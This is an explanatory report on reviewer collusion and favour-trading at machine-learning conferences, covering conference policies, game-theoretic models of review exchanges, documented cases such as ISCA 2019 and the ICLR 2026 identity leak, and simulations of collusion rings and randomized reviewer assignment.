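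Conferences expect area chairs to find experts, and several encourage them to use their contacts when a review is late. Feeling indebted to a friend who helped becomes a problem if the area chair returns the favour by going easy on the friend's next submission. Writing an emergency review for the friend next year would return the favour without harming other authors.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* tells reviewers and area chairs to judge submissions only on their contents, and bars anyone with close ties to the authors from helping to decide on a paper. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) sets similar rules for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs ACL Rolling Review. Reviewers who notice a conflict of interest must report it and decline the paper. But often only the reviewer knows that they recognised a friend's work, and even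 they may not know whether they would have given a stranger the same score. Being more lenient with a friend's paper is favouritism, but it is favour-trading only if the reviewer also hopes for something in return.

Neither policy mentions returning one invitation with another, and a rule against it would be hard to write, since someone who runs good workshops may well make a good area chair. The invitation can still be valuable because one appointment can lead to the next. In 2025, NeurIPS counted previous service as an area chair in favour of people who nominated themselves.

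All three organisations forbid agreements to exchange reviews, but word the ban differently. NeurIPS prohibits authors from secretly cooperating with reviewers or area chairs to get favourable reviews. It can reject all papers under consideration from the people involved, give their names to other conferences and inform their employers. Cahill and colleagues prohibit reviewers and editors from deliberately colluding to manipulate reviews unfairly. ICML goes furthest by forbidding collusion "whether explicit or tacit".

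Suppose two colleagues have been generous to each other's papers for years without discussing it. This is probably not secret cooperation in the NeurIPS sense. It might count as tacit collusion at ICML, but ICML's only example is an "arrangement" between authors and reviewers, and an unspoken habit doesn't easily fit that word.

NeurIPS also forbids some conversations that would make favours easier to trade. Reviewers and area chairs may not ask one another about their own submissions, or discuss an assigned paper with colleagues not assigned to it. So a reviewer breaks the rules just by asking a friend on the committee, "Are you handling my paper?" NeurIPS tells reviewers to report anyone who presses them for a positive or negative review.

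### How reciprocal reviewing differs

Despite its name, reciprocal reviewing differs from favour-trading because the author owes work to the conference. The author meets this obligation by reviewing whichever papers the conference assigns, and a harsh review counts as much as a kind one. In favour-trading, a reviewer owes a particular person and can return the favour only by doing something that helps that person.

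The conference can also openly enforce the reviewing it requires of authors. NeurIPS hides the reviews of an author's own paper until that author has finished their assigned reviews, or until two days before the reply period ends. Two people who have secretly agreed to exchange reviews can't complain to the program chairs if one of them breaks the agreement.

Reciprocal reviewing probably makes favour-trading easier because it brings more authors into the reviewer pool. Two authors can exchange reviews only if both are reviewers.

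Under ACL Rolling Review's new policy, a paper's "service contributor" owes reviews to the organisers, but may take on the work as a favour to authors they know. The rules allow this favour, and the organisers know who is doing it for whom. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* had already allowed authors to nominate an experienced colleague outside the author list. ACL Rolling Review now limits each contributor to two submissions and threatens sanctions against people who systematically endorse spam.

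### Gift authorship

A gift authorship is a place in the author list for someone who did not contribute to the work. ICML says that the authors should be exactly the people who made a significant contribution. Cahill and colleagues require every author to meet four conditions:

- They contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting or interpreting its data.
- They drafted the paper or revised it critically.
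- They approved the final version.
- They accept responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work.

Someone who only lends their name fails the first two.

ICLR's rules for 2027 give authors a new reason to look for such a person. Each author may have only one submission without a qualified reviewer among its authors, so newcomers who have written three papers together need a qualified co-author for two of them. In their explanation of the policy, the program chairs acknowledge that this gives qualified researchers an incentive to "peddle 'gift authorships'". They say they are monitoring for such arrangements, and they ask senior researchers to refuse them and people to report them.

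This is a warning about incentives, not evidence that anyone has sold or given away authorships. But quite a few papers could be affected. Of the papers submitted in 2026 with no author on the reviewing committee, about 40% (roughly 1,600) had authors who submitted more than one such paper. Fewer of these would have needed another author, because each author could still have submitted one paper.

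ICLR also limits everyone to 20 submissions, partly to stop people from using co-authorship to get around the newcomer limit on a very large scale, but this still leaves a lot of room for gift authorship. ICLR's author guidelines set the same minimum of six reviews for someone with 20 submissions as for someone with three, so each additional gift authorship could add very little to the giver's reviewing load.

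Researchers have other reasons to refuse to lend their names to strangers' papers. ICLR publishes authors' names on every submission after the decisions, including rejected ones, so a researcher could be publicly listed on a very weak paper. At ICML, the program chairs may reject all of a researcher's papers if a co-author abuses the review process, even if the researcher knew nothing about it.

ACL Rolling Review's approach seems better on this point, because a qualified colleague can help a newcomer get a paper reviewed without pretending to have written it, whereas at ICLR the helper has to be an author. Some helpers may still want authorship in return.

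Gift authorship needs relatively little trust. The added author's name is on the paper by the deadline, and ICLR allows no changes to the author list after that, so the other authors can't remove it once the paper has qualified. The added author also has a reason to do the promised reviewing, because ICLR may otherwise reject a paper with their name on it. Exchanging favourable reviews is much harder to arrange, because each person has to rely on the other to keep their side of the deal later.

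### Why a single exchange should fail

Xing and Brian model this problem in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*. They consider two authors who have never met, since people now advertise publicly for partners. Their model has four stages:

1. One author offers to exchange reviews, and the other responds.
2. They tell each other which submissions are theirs. One of them has to go first.
3. Each bids on the other's paper.
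4. If the conference assigns them to each other's papers, each decides whether to write an inflated review or an honest one.

Suppose Ana and Ben have made a deal and reached its last stage, where each has received the other's paper. Writing an inflated review takes Ana extra effort, because it has to convince the area chair and the other reviewers, and it carries some risk of punishment. She wants a good review of her own paper in return, but Ben writes that review, and nothing she writes about his paper will change it.

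Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Say that receiving a favourable review is worth 10 and giving one costs 2. An honest review costs nothing extra and is worth nothing extra to the author who receives it. Ana's result is then:

| | Ben writes a favourable review | Ben reviews honestly |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana writes a favourable review** | 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 |
| **Ana reviews honestly** | 10 | 0 |

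Ana gets 2 more if she reviews honestly, whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so both review honestly and get 0, although each would have got 8 if they had kept the deal. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The rest of the deal then stops making sense too. If Ana expects Ben to review honestly, she has no reason to use a bid on his paper. If neither of them will bid, neither has a reason to reveal which papers are theirs, since the other might report them. And if neither will reveal a paper, neither has a reason to offer the deal.

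Making a favourable review more valuable doesn't give Ana a reason to keep her side of the deal. If the review were worth 1,000 instead of 10, she would be keener to make a deal but would still save 2 by breaking it. Xing and Brian conclude that high rewards alone can't explain why people exchange reviews, and that something must leave cheaters worse off.

This conclusion assumes that people care only about the gains and losses in the model. Someone who feels bound by a promise might keep a one-off deal, but many people would refuse to write a dishonest review even if they would gain from it.

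### What repetition changes

Xing and Brian identify three things that could make partners keep to a deal. Major conferences have deadlines every two to three months, so the same two people can help each other again. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, so they can look for signs that a partner has cheated. If the partners met in an online group, its members can remember who failed to return a favour.

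The same invented numbers show the effect of repetition. Suppose Ana and Ben review each other's papers at every conference, with no known end, and each can see exactly what the other did. They trade favours until one of them breaks the deal, and then both review honestly forever.

Let $\delta$ be how much Ana values the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if she is impatient or thinks the partnership may end. If she keeps cooperating, the total value to her is

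$$8 + 8\delta + 8\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{8}{1-\delta}$$

If she cheats now, she gets 10 and then nothing. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{8}{1-\delta} \ge 10, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge 0.2$$

So the deal holds if Ana values the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. Even if she thought the partnership had only a one-in-four chance of continuing, it would be worth keeping her word, provided she was patient. The threshold is what she loses by doing a favour divided by what she gains from receiving one, 2/10. Here a higher reward does matter, since a review worth 20 would lower the threshold to 0.1.

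The threshold also falls when reviews take less effort to write. If a language model made a convincing inflated review easier to write, so that the total burden fell from 2 to 1, the threshold would also be 0.1. Authors could also write the reviews of their own papers and send them to their partners to submit. In Xing and Brian's simulation of 20,000 people, 68% could sustain an exchange when they wrote the reviews by hand, compared with 92% with a language model and 95% when authors supplied the text. These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. For example, the figure for handwritten reviews ranged from 52% to 87% depending on how much people differed in how they valued a favourable review.

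### Why real exchanges are less stable

Ana and Ben can't be sure of being assigned each other's papers. Suppose each has a 50% chance after bidding, and that using up a bid is a loss of 1. The expected gain per round is then 5 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the threshold rises to 2/5, or 0.4.

Bids are also private, so if Ben does not review Ana's paper, she cannot tell whether he bid on it and was not assigned it, or never bid. If Ana ends the deal the first time this happens, she has a 50% chance of ending it with an honest partner. If she forgives several misses in a row, Ben can stop bidding and still receive favourable reviews until she ends the deal.

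At a double-blind conference, Ana sees several reviews without names, so she can't always be certain whether Ben delivered a favourable one. Xing and Brian assume that she can be, once he has been assigned to her paper. If one review is favourable, Ben can say it was his. He could prove it with a screenshot or by telling her in advance what the review would say, but either would create more evidence against them both. If every review is harsh, Ana knows he did not deliver, but he can still say he was never assigned.

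The deal also works only if the partners don't know when it will end. If both know which conference will be Ben's last, each gains by cheating there, because the other can't retaliate later. Since both expect to be cheated at the last conference, they have nothing to lose by cheating at the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier conference.

Finally, one of them has to reveal their paper first. Suppose Ana thinks there is a probability $q$ that Ben is a genuine partner, and that otherwise he will report her. If a lasting partnership is worth $W$ and being reported would cost her $L$, she should go ahead only if

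$$qW \ge (1-q)L, \quad \text{which means} \quad q \ge \frac{L}{W+L}$$

In the simple version without uncertain assignment, $W$ is 8/(1 − 0.5) = 16 if she values each round at half the one before. If she would lose 24 by being reported, she needs to be at least 60% sure of Ben. If she instead values each round at 0.8 times the one before, $W$ is 40 and she needs to be only 37.5% sure. This could explain why some people send incriminating details to strangers. A partnership that could last for years may be worth the risk.

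The model shows how exchanges between strangers could last, but not how many do last. Conferences do not publish the bids or assignments needed to test the model, and Xing and Brian had to assume several values, including the size of the penalty and the loss from being reported.

### Favours between colleagues

Xing and Brian assume that colleagues, unlike strangers, already have a reason to cooperate because of their ongoing relationship, but they do not measure this effect. No study seems to have measured how machine-learning researchers return favours in reviewing, so any account of how colleagues do this is an inference.

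Colleagues can exchange favours other than reviews, such as writing letters of recommendation, inviting each other to speak, hiring each other's students and suggesting each other for committees. If Ben never gets assigned to review his old colleague Ana's papers, he can still return a favour by recommending her student for a job. Neither of them needs to keep count, and other people may also be more helpful to someone known for being generous.

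Even a single favour could be worthwhile, because a small risk to a valuable relationship can matter as much as the promise of a review in return. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ben's future goodwill is worth 50 to Ana and that a harsh review would carry a 5% chance of losing it. Her expected loss from a harsh review is 2.5, which is more than the 2 she loses by being lenient. She might then go easy on his paper even if he will never review one of hers.

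Colleagues also avoid most of the risks that strangers take. Ana may recognise Ben's paper without being told which is his. She doesn't have to make an offer that he could report, and if neither mentions a favour, an investigator will find no messages about one.

Anonymity discourages favour-trading, because Ana can be honest without risking the friendship if Ben can't tell who wrote the harsh review. This protection is weaker if he can guess from the writing or the subject, and it failed altogether for many reviewers in the ICLR 2026 leak. Ana may also want to protect her reputation for good judgement, since people will trust her letters of recommendation less if they think she praises all her friends.

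Conflict-of-interest rules stop many of the closest colleagues from reviewing each other's papers, so favours are most likely between people who know each other well but have no listed tie. Strangers who met online would also have no listed tie, but they would first have to build trust.

Ana may also be lenient because she likes Ben, without expecting anything back. Making it harder for partners to check on each other could end a deal between strangers, but it would not affect this kind of leniency.

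## What cases of collusion have come to light?

The best-established case comes from computer architecture rather than machine learning, and its investigators did not report that anyone had exchanged favours. The fullest account of review trading at a machine-learning conference comes from one researcher, who withheld the conference's name and the evidence.

The table grades the known cases by who has confirmed them. An official finding comes from a body that had the power to investigate, gave the accused a chance to respond and published its conclusions. An organiser's account comes from the people running a conference or its software, who describe what they found but keep the evidence private. An allegation is a claim that nobody with access to the records has confirmed.

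| Case | Grade | Did people exchange favourable reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Ring at an unnamed AI conference, reported in 2021 | Organisers' account, at second hand | Yes, according to the account |
| ISCA 2019 (computer architecture) | Official finding | ACM found collusion over a paper but reported no exchange |
| Fake reviewer profiles, 2024 and 2025 | Platform's account | Some did, but the basic scheme was to review one's own papers |
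| Online posts seeking partners, reported in 2026 | The posts are public; any completed exchange is an allegation | Unknown |
| Deceptive bidding at NeurIPS | Organisers' account | Not stated |
| ICLR 2026, after the identity leak | Organisers' account | Some people tried to collude, on unknown terms |

### A ring at an unnamed conference

*Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes a collusion ring, a group of reviewers who agree to favour each other's papers. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped to organise three or four large conferences, published it as a warning in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

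Members of the ring told each other the titles of their submissions, so they knew which anonymous papers to look for. They concealed their conflicts of interest and bid on those papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. If the conference assigned them the papers, they wrote very positive reviews, and they may also have lobbied area chairs privately. Occasionally they found out who the other reviewers were and sent threatening emails to those they thought they could influence. Some temporarily changed their names in the conference system during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

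Littman does not explain how the colluders concealed their conflicts of interest. They could simply have said nothing, since the conferences he describes asked reviewers to declare their own conflicts. He also argues that sharing paper titles created a serious conflict in itself, which no conference could have found in an employment history or a list of co-authors.

The conference's program chairs discovered the ring and spent "countless hours" documenting it. Littman had no reason to doubt their conclusions. He does not say how many people and papers were involved, whether the reviews changed any decisions, or whether the chairs punished anyone or rejected any papers. He withheld the conference's name because he thought that naming names could do more harm than good. He warns that conferences may never be able to hold colluders to account without better investigative tools.

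This is better evidence than a rumour, because program chairs can see bids, accounts and reviewers' names. But Littman is reporting other people's conclusions, and the accused do not get to give their side. He also presents the steps as how "a collusion ring works", so it is unclear whether the chairs saw all of them at this conference.

Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'plot promotions using conference collusion rings'* (2021) adds that three conferences held in 2019, also unnamed, had found evidence of such practices. One may be the conference in Littman's article and another may be ISCA, so they are not necessarily three new cases. After the article appeared, researchers in other parts of computer science contacted Littman with similar stories.

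### The ISCA 2019 investigations

Specialist groups within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sponsor the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA). Accounts of what happened at its 2019 meeting contradict each other, mainly because the first two of three inquiries found nothing.

Huixiang Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Florida, died by suicide on 13 June 2019. That month, researchers asked ACM and IEEE to investigate widely circulated claims of bullying, leaked reviewer identities and improper influence on ISCA's reviews. ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) gives the sequence that followed:

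| Inquiry | Who investigated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACM's own, from June 2019 | Headquarters staff, working with two ACM ethics committees | No tangible evidence of wrongdoing |
| The sponsoring groups' joint committee, until December 2019 | Senior computer architects, some of them from ISCA's program committee | No tangible evidence of wrongdoing |
| The Joint Investigative Committee, 2020 | ACM and IEEE volunteers, with outside lawyers, investigators and forensic experts | "Clear and convincing evidence" of misconduct |

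The sources disagree about how independent the joint committee was. ACM says its members came from the conference's leadership. Falsafi and Torrellas, in *Information about the ISCA'19 investigation*, say that only two of its four members sat on the program committee and that none had reviewed the paper. Their account is probably right, because they chaired the two sponsoring groups and are more specific. They also say that ACM and IEEE representatives took part throughout.

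The dates are also confusing. In *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*, the same two chairs announced that there was "no evidence of misconduct" in the review of the paper. IEEE TCCA's *Improving the Computer Architecture Conference Review Process* dates this announcement to 15 February 2020, the day after ACM and IEEE announced the new investigation. That is probably just the date it was posted, since the page gives the same date to four separate statements. ACM says the joint committee had finished in December.

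New evidence emerged in January 2020 from a witness whom the earlier investigators had not interviewed and from an anonymous blogger, who published reviewer comments, author names and details of submissions. ACM calls this the first verifiable evidence that someone had breached ISCA's double-blind review. The leaders of SIGARCH, ACM's computer-architecture group, say they had been pressing for an independent investigation since July 2019. They also say that ACM's confidentiality rules and its demand that accusers identify themselves made it difficult to respond quickly.

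According to SIGARCH's *An update from Joint Investigative Committee (JIC)*, the new committee's volunteers had no direct connection to computer architecture. Their investigators contacted about 75 program committee members, interviewed roughly 20 people, translated hundreds of messages and examined several devices. The work took more than 800 hours.

ACM's Publications Board considered the results on 29 October 2020 and concluded unanimously that:

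- Several people had deliberately and repeatedly shared the names of ISCA reviewers and the scores they gave.
- These people had colluded to support a submission by asking others to draft messages for posting in the review system.
- People had also breached reviewer confidentiality at two other architecture conferences, HPCA 2019 and ASPLOS 2017.
- An ISCA author had coerced a co-author into going ahead with a submission, although the co-author had repeatedly said that its results might be wrong.

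The board found signs of other wrongdoing but could not tie them to particular people with enough certainty. The penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban from publishing or reviewing with ACM, and ACM's president rejected every appeal. ACM published its conclusions on 8 February 2021 without naming anyone or saying how many people it had punished.

This case is collusion in the ordinary sense, because people secretly worked together to get a paper through review. ACM did not say whether the helpers got or expected anything in return, so the case does not prove that reviews were traded. SIGARCH separately mentioned people at other conferences who allegedly asked reviewers to support a paper, but it did not give the outcome of those complaints.

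The ISCA case also shows that an inquiry finding nothing is weak evidence that no collusion took place. Interviews and anonymous complaints had produced no proof, and the case depended on leaked documents, private messages and the contents of people's devices. The program chairs of a conference with 20,000 submissions have no power to seize laptops and could not spend 800 hours on each suspicious paper.

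### Reviewers who did not exist

Some authors have invented fake reviewers to favour their papers. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, report that OpenReview's staff found 94 fake reviewer and meta-reviewer profiles at several AI conferences during investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. All four researchers work for OpenReview or sit on its board, so this is the platform's own account.

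The scheme exploits the open forms that conferences use to recruit volunteer reviewers. A dishonest author signs up under the name of a real, qualified researcher but gives an email address that the author controls. The program chairs check the researcher's publications, find them suitable and send an invitation to that address. The author then bids on their own papers, or adjusts the fake profile or the paper so that the software calculates a close match, and gives the papers favourable reviews.

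Checking email addresses did not stop this. All 94 profiles had a verified address, 92 from reputable universities and two using the domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so an impostor with access to one account could create another that resembled a colleague's name. Conferences also often reuse the previous year's reviewer list, so an impostor who escaped notice once could be invited repeatedly.

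Most of this fraud is different from favour-trading, because an author who reviews their own paper owes nobody a favour. Shah and colleagues describe a variant in which two dishonest researchers help each other, but do not say how many of the profiles it involved or how many impostors received the papers they wanted. Some people made several profiles, so there were fewer than 94 culprits if each worked alone.

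### Offers to strangers

In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian reproduce three public threads of people looking for partners to exchange reviews with. They found such posts in WhatsApp groups, on Telegram channels and on X. A typical post names a conference and a subject, and proposes that two people bid on each other's papers and that whoever is assigned the other's paper give it a high score. One post invites researchers on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) to "help each other out".

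People reply and group themselves by subject. Some warn that a stranger might report them, and one points out that a partner who has been assigned the paper could break the agreement.

The posts are good evidence that some people want to trade reviews and are willing to ask strangers, but poor evidence that any trade took place. Someone who replies to a post may never follow up, or may be collecting evidence. Confirming a trade would require seeing both people's bids, assignments and reviews, and Xing and Brian had none of these. Their figures on what colluders gain come from a simulation.

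Readers can't check the posts for themselves either, because Xing and Brian translated and lightly paraphrased them, and removed the names, dates and conferences so that nobody could trace the people involved. That was reasonable, since those people might be innocent, but it also prevents anyone from matching a post to a paper. Xing and Brian say that the posts recur in every submission cycle, but don't give a count.

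Conference organisers are also concerned about collusive bidding. *CABAL* (2026), a study of the practice, cites a "Statement on Potential Collusion During Reviewer Bidding" and a letter on bidding integrity, both from the AAAI conference for 2027. The word "potential" means that the collusion was suspected but not established.

In their 2026 handbook, the NeurIPS organisers say that "a small number of reviewers" engaged in deceptive bidding in past years. The statement appears under the heading "Anti-collusion", so they presumably mean reviewers who bid on papers to help particular authors. They do not say which years, how many reviewers they caught, or whether those reviewers were assigned the papers they bid on. Under the 2026 rules, the program chairs must let the accused respond before deciding, but the chairs' decision is final and they may have little time to make it.

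### The ICLR 2026 identity leak

ICLR's organisers learned of the OpenReview fault behind the leak on 27 November 2025. According to ICLR, OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but an hour after that the organisers learned that a dataset covering more than 10,000 ICLR papers was already circulating. The next morning they found that someone had identified the reviewers in public comments on 600 papers.

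The fault also affected conferences other than ICLR. According to root's summary in *ICLR = I Can Locate Reviewer*, OpenReview traced it to a profile-search function and said that it exposed identities across conferences. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* also reports that many conferences were affected, and treats any use of the leaked names as a serious violation. The damage elsewhere seems to have been smaller. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that server logs showed someone had uncovered the area chair or senior area chair on nine papers. The organisers replaced those chairs as a precaution, though they had no evidence that the papers' authors had made the searches.

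The collusion attempts reported to ICLR were between authors and reviewers, but the organisers also found that third parties had offered reviewers bribes. root relays unconfirmed claims that authors emailed reviewers to ask for higher scores, sometimes offering money.

ICLR had reports that people might have known about the fault since 11 November, so it could not assume that only the most recent scores were tainted. It reset both the text and the scores of the reviews, which also erased honest changes, such as a score raised after a convincing reply. The new area chairs had to read the existing discussion and judge where it would have led. ICLR gave them until 6 January to finish, put them in groups of three to consult on difficult papers, and offered to recruit emergency area chairs.

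ICLR later reported that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years. It investigated every reported case of collusion, threats or harassment, banned the offenders who belonged to its community and desk-rejected their papers. It did not publish the number of cases.

The leak probably prompted more collusion attempts than it uncovered. ICLR's two accounts describe people who approached reviewers after learning their names, but they don't mention an existing ring or a pair of authors who had been trading reviews. It is unclear whether the authors who approached reviewers offered a favour in return or just asked for a better score.

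The stolen data could in principle show which authors had reviewed each other's papers. But using it would violate the conferences' rules, and two specialists in a small subject may well receive each other's papers to review by chance. Even if they also gave each other high scores, they might just have liked each other's work.

### How common is collusion?

There is no reliable estimate of how many reviewers collude or how many papers benefit. The closest is a survey of reviewers and meta-reviewers at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that 12 of 167 respondents (7%) had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers of the same paper could see each other's names. Another 14 were unsure.

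That is not a rate of collusion, because the question covered respondents' experience at any conference, and only one of the 12 was describing UAI 2022. The question also covered more than collusion, since one of its examples was reviewers contacting each other outside the system. Two of the six people who gave details complained about famous researchers using their status to sway the discussion, which Rastogi and colleagues say may not count as dishonest. But the question left out collusion that did not depend on reviewers seeing each other's names.

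Only about a fifth of the people invited answered. If nobody who ignored the survey had seen anything dishonest, the true figure would be about 1.5% instead of 7%. If people who had seen something were less willing to answer, it would be higher than 7%. The survey also counted witnesses rather than incidents, so it would count an attempt four times if four people noticed it and miss any that stayed secret.

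Some experts say the problem has grown. From February to May 2023, a working group of the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, heard from professional societies, university investigators, recent program chairs and the makers of conference software. Aiken and Amato, in *New CRA Report Addresses Growing Integrity Concerns in Computing Research*, say the group heard evidence that abuses of peer review had "significantly increased" and considered them the most immediate and serious threat to research integrity. They give no figures, and conferences had also become much larger, so the number of cases could have risen even if the share of dishonest reviewers had not.

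The known cases came to light because somebody leaked documents, posted an offer in public, created a suspicious-looking account, or approached a reviewer who complained. Two old colleagues who quietly help each other do none of these things, so the known cases probably over-represent strangers and careless people, and provide very little evidence about favours within personal networks.

Even the organisers' wording is consistent with a wide range of rates of deceptive bidding. If one in a thousand of NeurIPS's main-program reviewers had bid deceptively in 2025, that would be about 20 people, which is a small number. One in a hundred would be about 200, and the program chairs might still have caught only a small number of them. Much higher rates are harder to reconcile with the ICLR scores that Arbuzov and colleagues analysed, though that analysis could miss rare or modest score inflation.

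## How much can colluding reviewers gain, and can assignment rules stop them?

In simulations, the effect of collusion ranges from raising a paper's chance of acceptance by a few percentage points to getting most of the colluders' papers accepted. Much of the difference comes from how easily reviewers can get assigned each other's papers by bidding on them. Conferences can reduce the influence of these bids with a modest loss in match quality, but the rules that do this apply only when software assigns the reviewers.

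Nobody has measured the gain at a real conference. Organisers do not release bids and assignments, and they cannot rerun the same conference without its colluders.

### Random assignment

Li and colleagues worked out how often a paper would reach an ally of its author if software picked reviewers at random. Suppose the author has $m$ allies in a pool of $A$ reviewers, and each paper gets $R$ reviewers. Authors can't review their own papers, so each of the $R$ places goes to an ally with probability $m/(A-1)$. The expected number of allies on the paper is therefore

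$$E = \frac{Rm}{A-1}$$

The chance of getting at least one ally lies between $1-e^{-E}$ and $E$, which are almost equal when $E$ is small.

Each member of a 20-member ring has 19 allies. With 10,000 reviewers and four reviews per paper,

$$E = \frac{4 \times 19}{9{,}999} \approx 0.0076$$

Fewer than one in a hundred of the ring's papers would get a friendly reviewer, and even a top score from that reviewer changes only about a third of decisions. In the simulation, collusion got about one in 400 of the ring's papers accepted (0.243%).

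This understates the risk at large conferences, because real software selects specialists instead of drawing from the whole pool. A more realistic value of $A$ is the number of people who could plausibly review the paper. For a five-member ring in a subject with 200 suitable reviewers, $E$ is 4 × 4/199, or about 0.08, which is ten times the exposure of the larger ring above.

### What bids change

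Li and colleagues then let the allies bid. The software grants each ally's bid with probability $\pi$ and fills the remaining places at random. The chance of at least one ally is now at least

$$1-(1-\pi)^m$$

The size of the pool does not appear in this formula, so a large pool no longer protects a conference that grants bids this way. If $\pi$ is 10%, the 20-member ring gets at least one ally onto a paper with probability $1-0.9^{19}$, or about 87%.

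| Share of allies' bids granted | Ring of 5: papers accepted through collusion | Ring of 20: papers accepted through collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None (random assignment) | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% | 29.2% | 71.0% |

The simulated conference accepts 27% of papers anyway, so 71.0% is close to the most that collusion could add.

Granting 30% of one reviewer's bids is plausible. Someone who bids on 30 papers and receives five has had 17% granted. Giving each of 19 people who bid on the same paper a 30% chance of getting it is much less realistic. On average 5.7 of them would succeed, but there are only four places, so the ring would usually fill the whole panel. A real area chair might question four perfect scores for an ordinary paper, but the model has no area chairs and accepts the papers with the highest average scores.

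### Marking down rivals

Colluders can also give low scores to papers from outside their ring. A lone reviewer gains little from this, because if they push a paper below the acceptance threshold, the rejected paper that takes its place is unlikely to be theirs. Suppose 200 rejected papers are equally likely to take the place and the reviewer wrote two of them. The expected gain is 2/200, or 0.01 acceptances. If the reviewer belongs to a 20-member ring whose members each have two such papers, the ring's expected gain is 40/200, or 0.2, and the reviewer runs the same risk of being caught.

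In the simulations, ring members marked down outsiders 12 to 23 percentage points more often than other reviewers did. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, inflated scores changed 4.4% of the accepted papers and lowered scores changed 0.7%. But lowered scores reduced the correlation between a paper's average score and its true quality by 0.20, while inflated scores barely affected it.

The incentive to mark rivals down also depends on how a conference limits submissions. Reviewers marked rivals down 10% of the time when every author had the same limit, and 61% of the time when an author's limit rose with their past scores.

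Li and colleagues also had language models play the reviewers. Ring members running on DeepSeek marked down outsiders in 75% of their opportunities to do so, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. About 44% of that gap remained when the researchers told ring members to care only about their own papers. Human reviewers may behave differently.

### Does a small circle of friends gain anything?

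Rings compete with each other as well as with honest authors. When Li and colleagues put rings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 members into one subject area, members of the three smallest rings did worse than they would have if nobody had colluded, while the largest ring gained the most.

In another version, agents chose their own allies, which is closer to how personal networks form. In an area of 100 people, agents limited to five allies each averaged 1.4, and the total quality of accepted papers fell by 0.6%. With a limit of 50, they averaged 34 allies and quality fell by 16%. So a few scattered friendships did little harm to the conference as a whole, though an individual author could still lose an acceptance because of them.

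### Why other simulations find smaller gains

| | Li and colleagues | *Looking for Bidding Teammates* | *CABAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Up to 10,000 | 9,000 | 140 |
| Reviews per paper | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Who colludes | One ring of 5 or 20 | Pairs and rings | Rings of 2 or 3, with about 20% or 50% of reviewing authors taking part |
| Main result | 0.055% to 71.0% of a ring's papers accepted through collusion | A pair raises a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2% | Scores about 2 points above those of honest reviewers of the same paper |

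Xing and Brian found that a colluding pair gains 3.2 percentage points. The gain peaks at 4.8 points for a ring of four, because further partners compete for the same three reviewer places on each paper. A colluding bid succeeded 31% of the time in their simulation, similar to the most generous case in Li and colleagues' model, but each author in a pair has only one ally, compared with 19 in that model. The inflated reviews also seem to have had less effect. A 3.2-point gain from a 31% chance of a friendly review suggests that about one in ten such reviews changed the decision, compared with nearly one in three for Li and colleagues, whose colluders always gave the top score.

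Xing and Brian also simulated a more organised attack by 5% of the reviewers, who hid their bids among genuine ones and manipulated the text matching. The attack pushed out 70 honest papers, about 5% of those accepted. The average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the displaced papers and their replacements were all close to the acceptance threshold. The organisers would therefore see nothing wrong in their overall statistics.

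*CABAL* simulates a conference in which language models review 100 synthetic papers. When colluders bid on their partners' papers, the share of those papers with at least one colluding reviewer rose from 28–30% to 72–77%. Bids had an unusually strong influence on assignments in this simulation. One step up the bidding scale was usually worth 2 points, while affinity scores rarely differed by more than 1, so a reviewer who bid higher almost always beat a better-qualified one. Papers that got a colluding reviewer gained an average of almost 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. The effect on the whole conference was small. With about a fifth of reviewing authors colluding, the average score rose from 4.34 to 4.47, and the 30 highest-scoring papers hardly changed.

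None of the three simulations includes an area chair who can discount a suspicious review. The simulated gains are therefore probably too large for colluders whose area chair is alert and too small for those whose area chair is a friend.

### Capping the chance of any match

The most direct defence is to limit the chance that a reviewer gets a particular paper. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed doing this by randomising assignments. The software still maximises the total weight of the match, but $x_{p,r}$ is now the probability that reviewer $r$ gets paper $p$, and it can't exceed a limit $Q$. The software then uses these probabilities to draw an assignment at random, keeping everyone within their workload limit.

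If $Q$ is 0.5, a reviewer who wants a friend's paper has at most an even chance of getting it, whatever they bid. In the earlier three-reviewer example, C took paper P from B by bidding eagerly. With this cap, C would get P half the time instead of always. But C would never have got P without the bid, so the cap weakens the manipulation but doesn't remove it.

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data from ICLR 2018, where a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the total match quality. They also simulated one dishonest reviewer. Under ordinary assignment, the reviewer with the eighth-best text match to a paper never got it without bidding, but always got it by choosing their bids well. The cap limited that chance to 50%.

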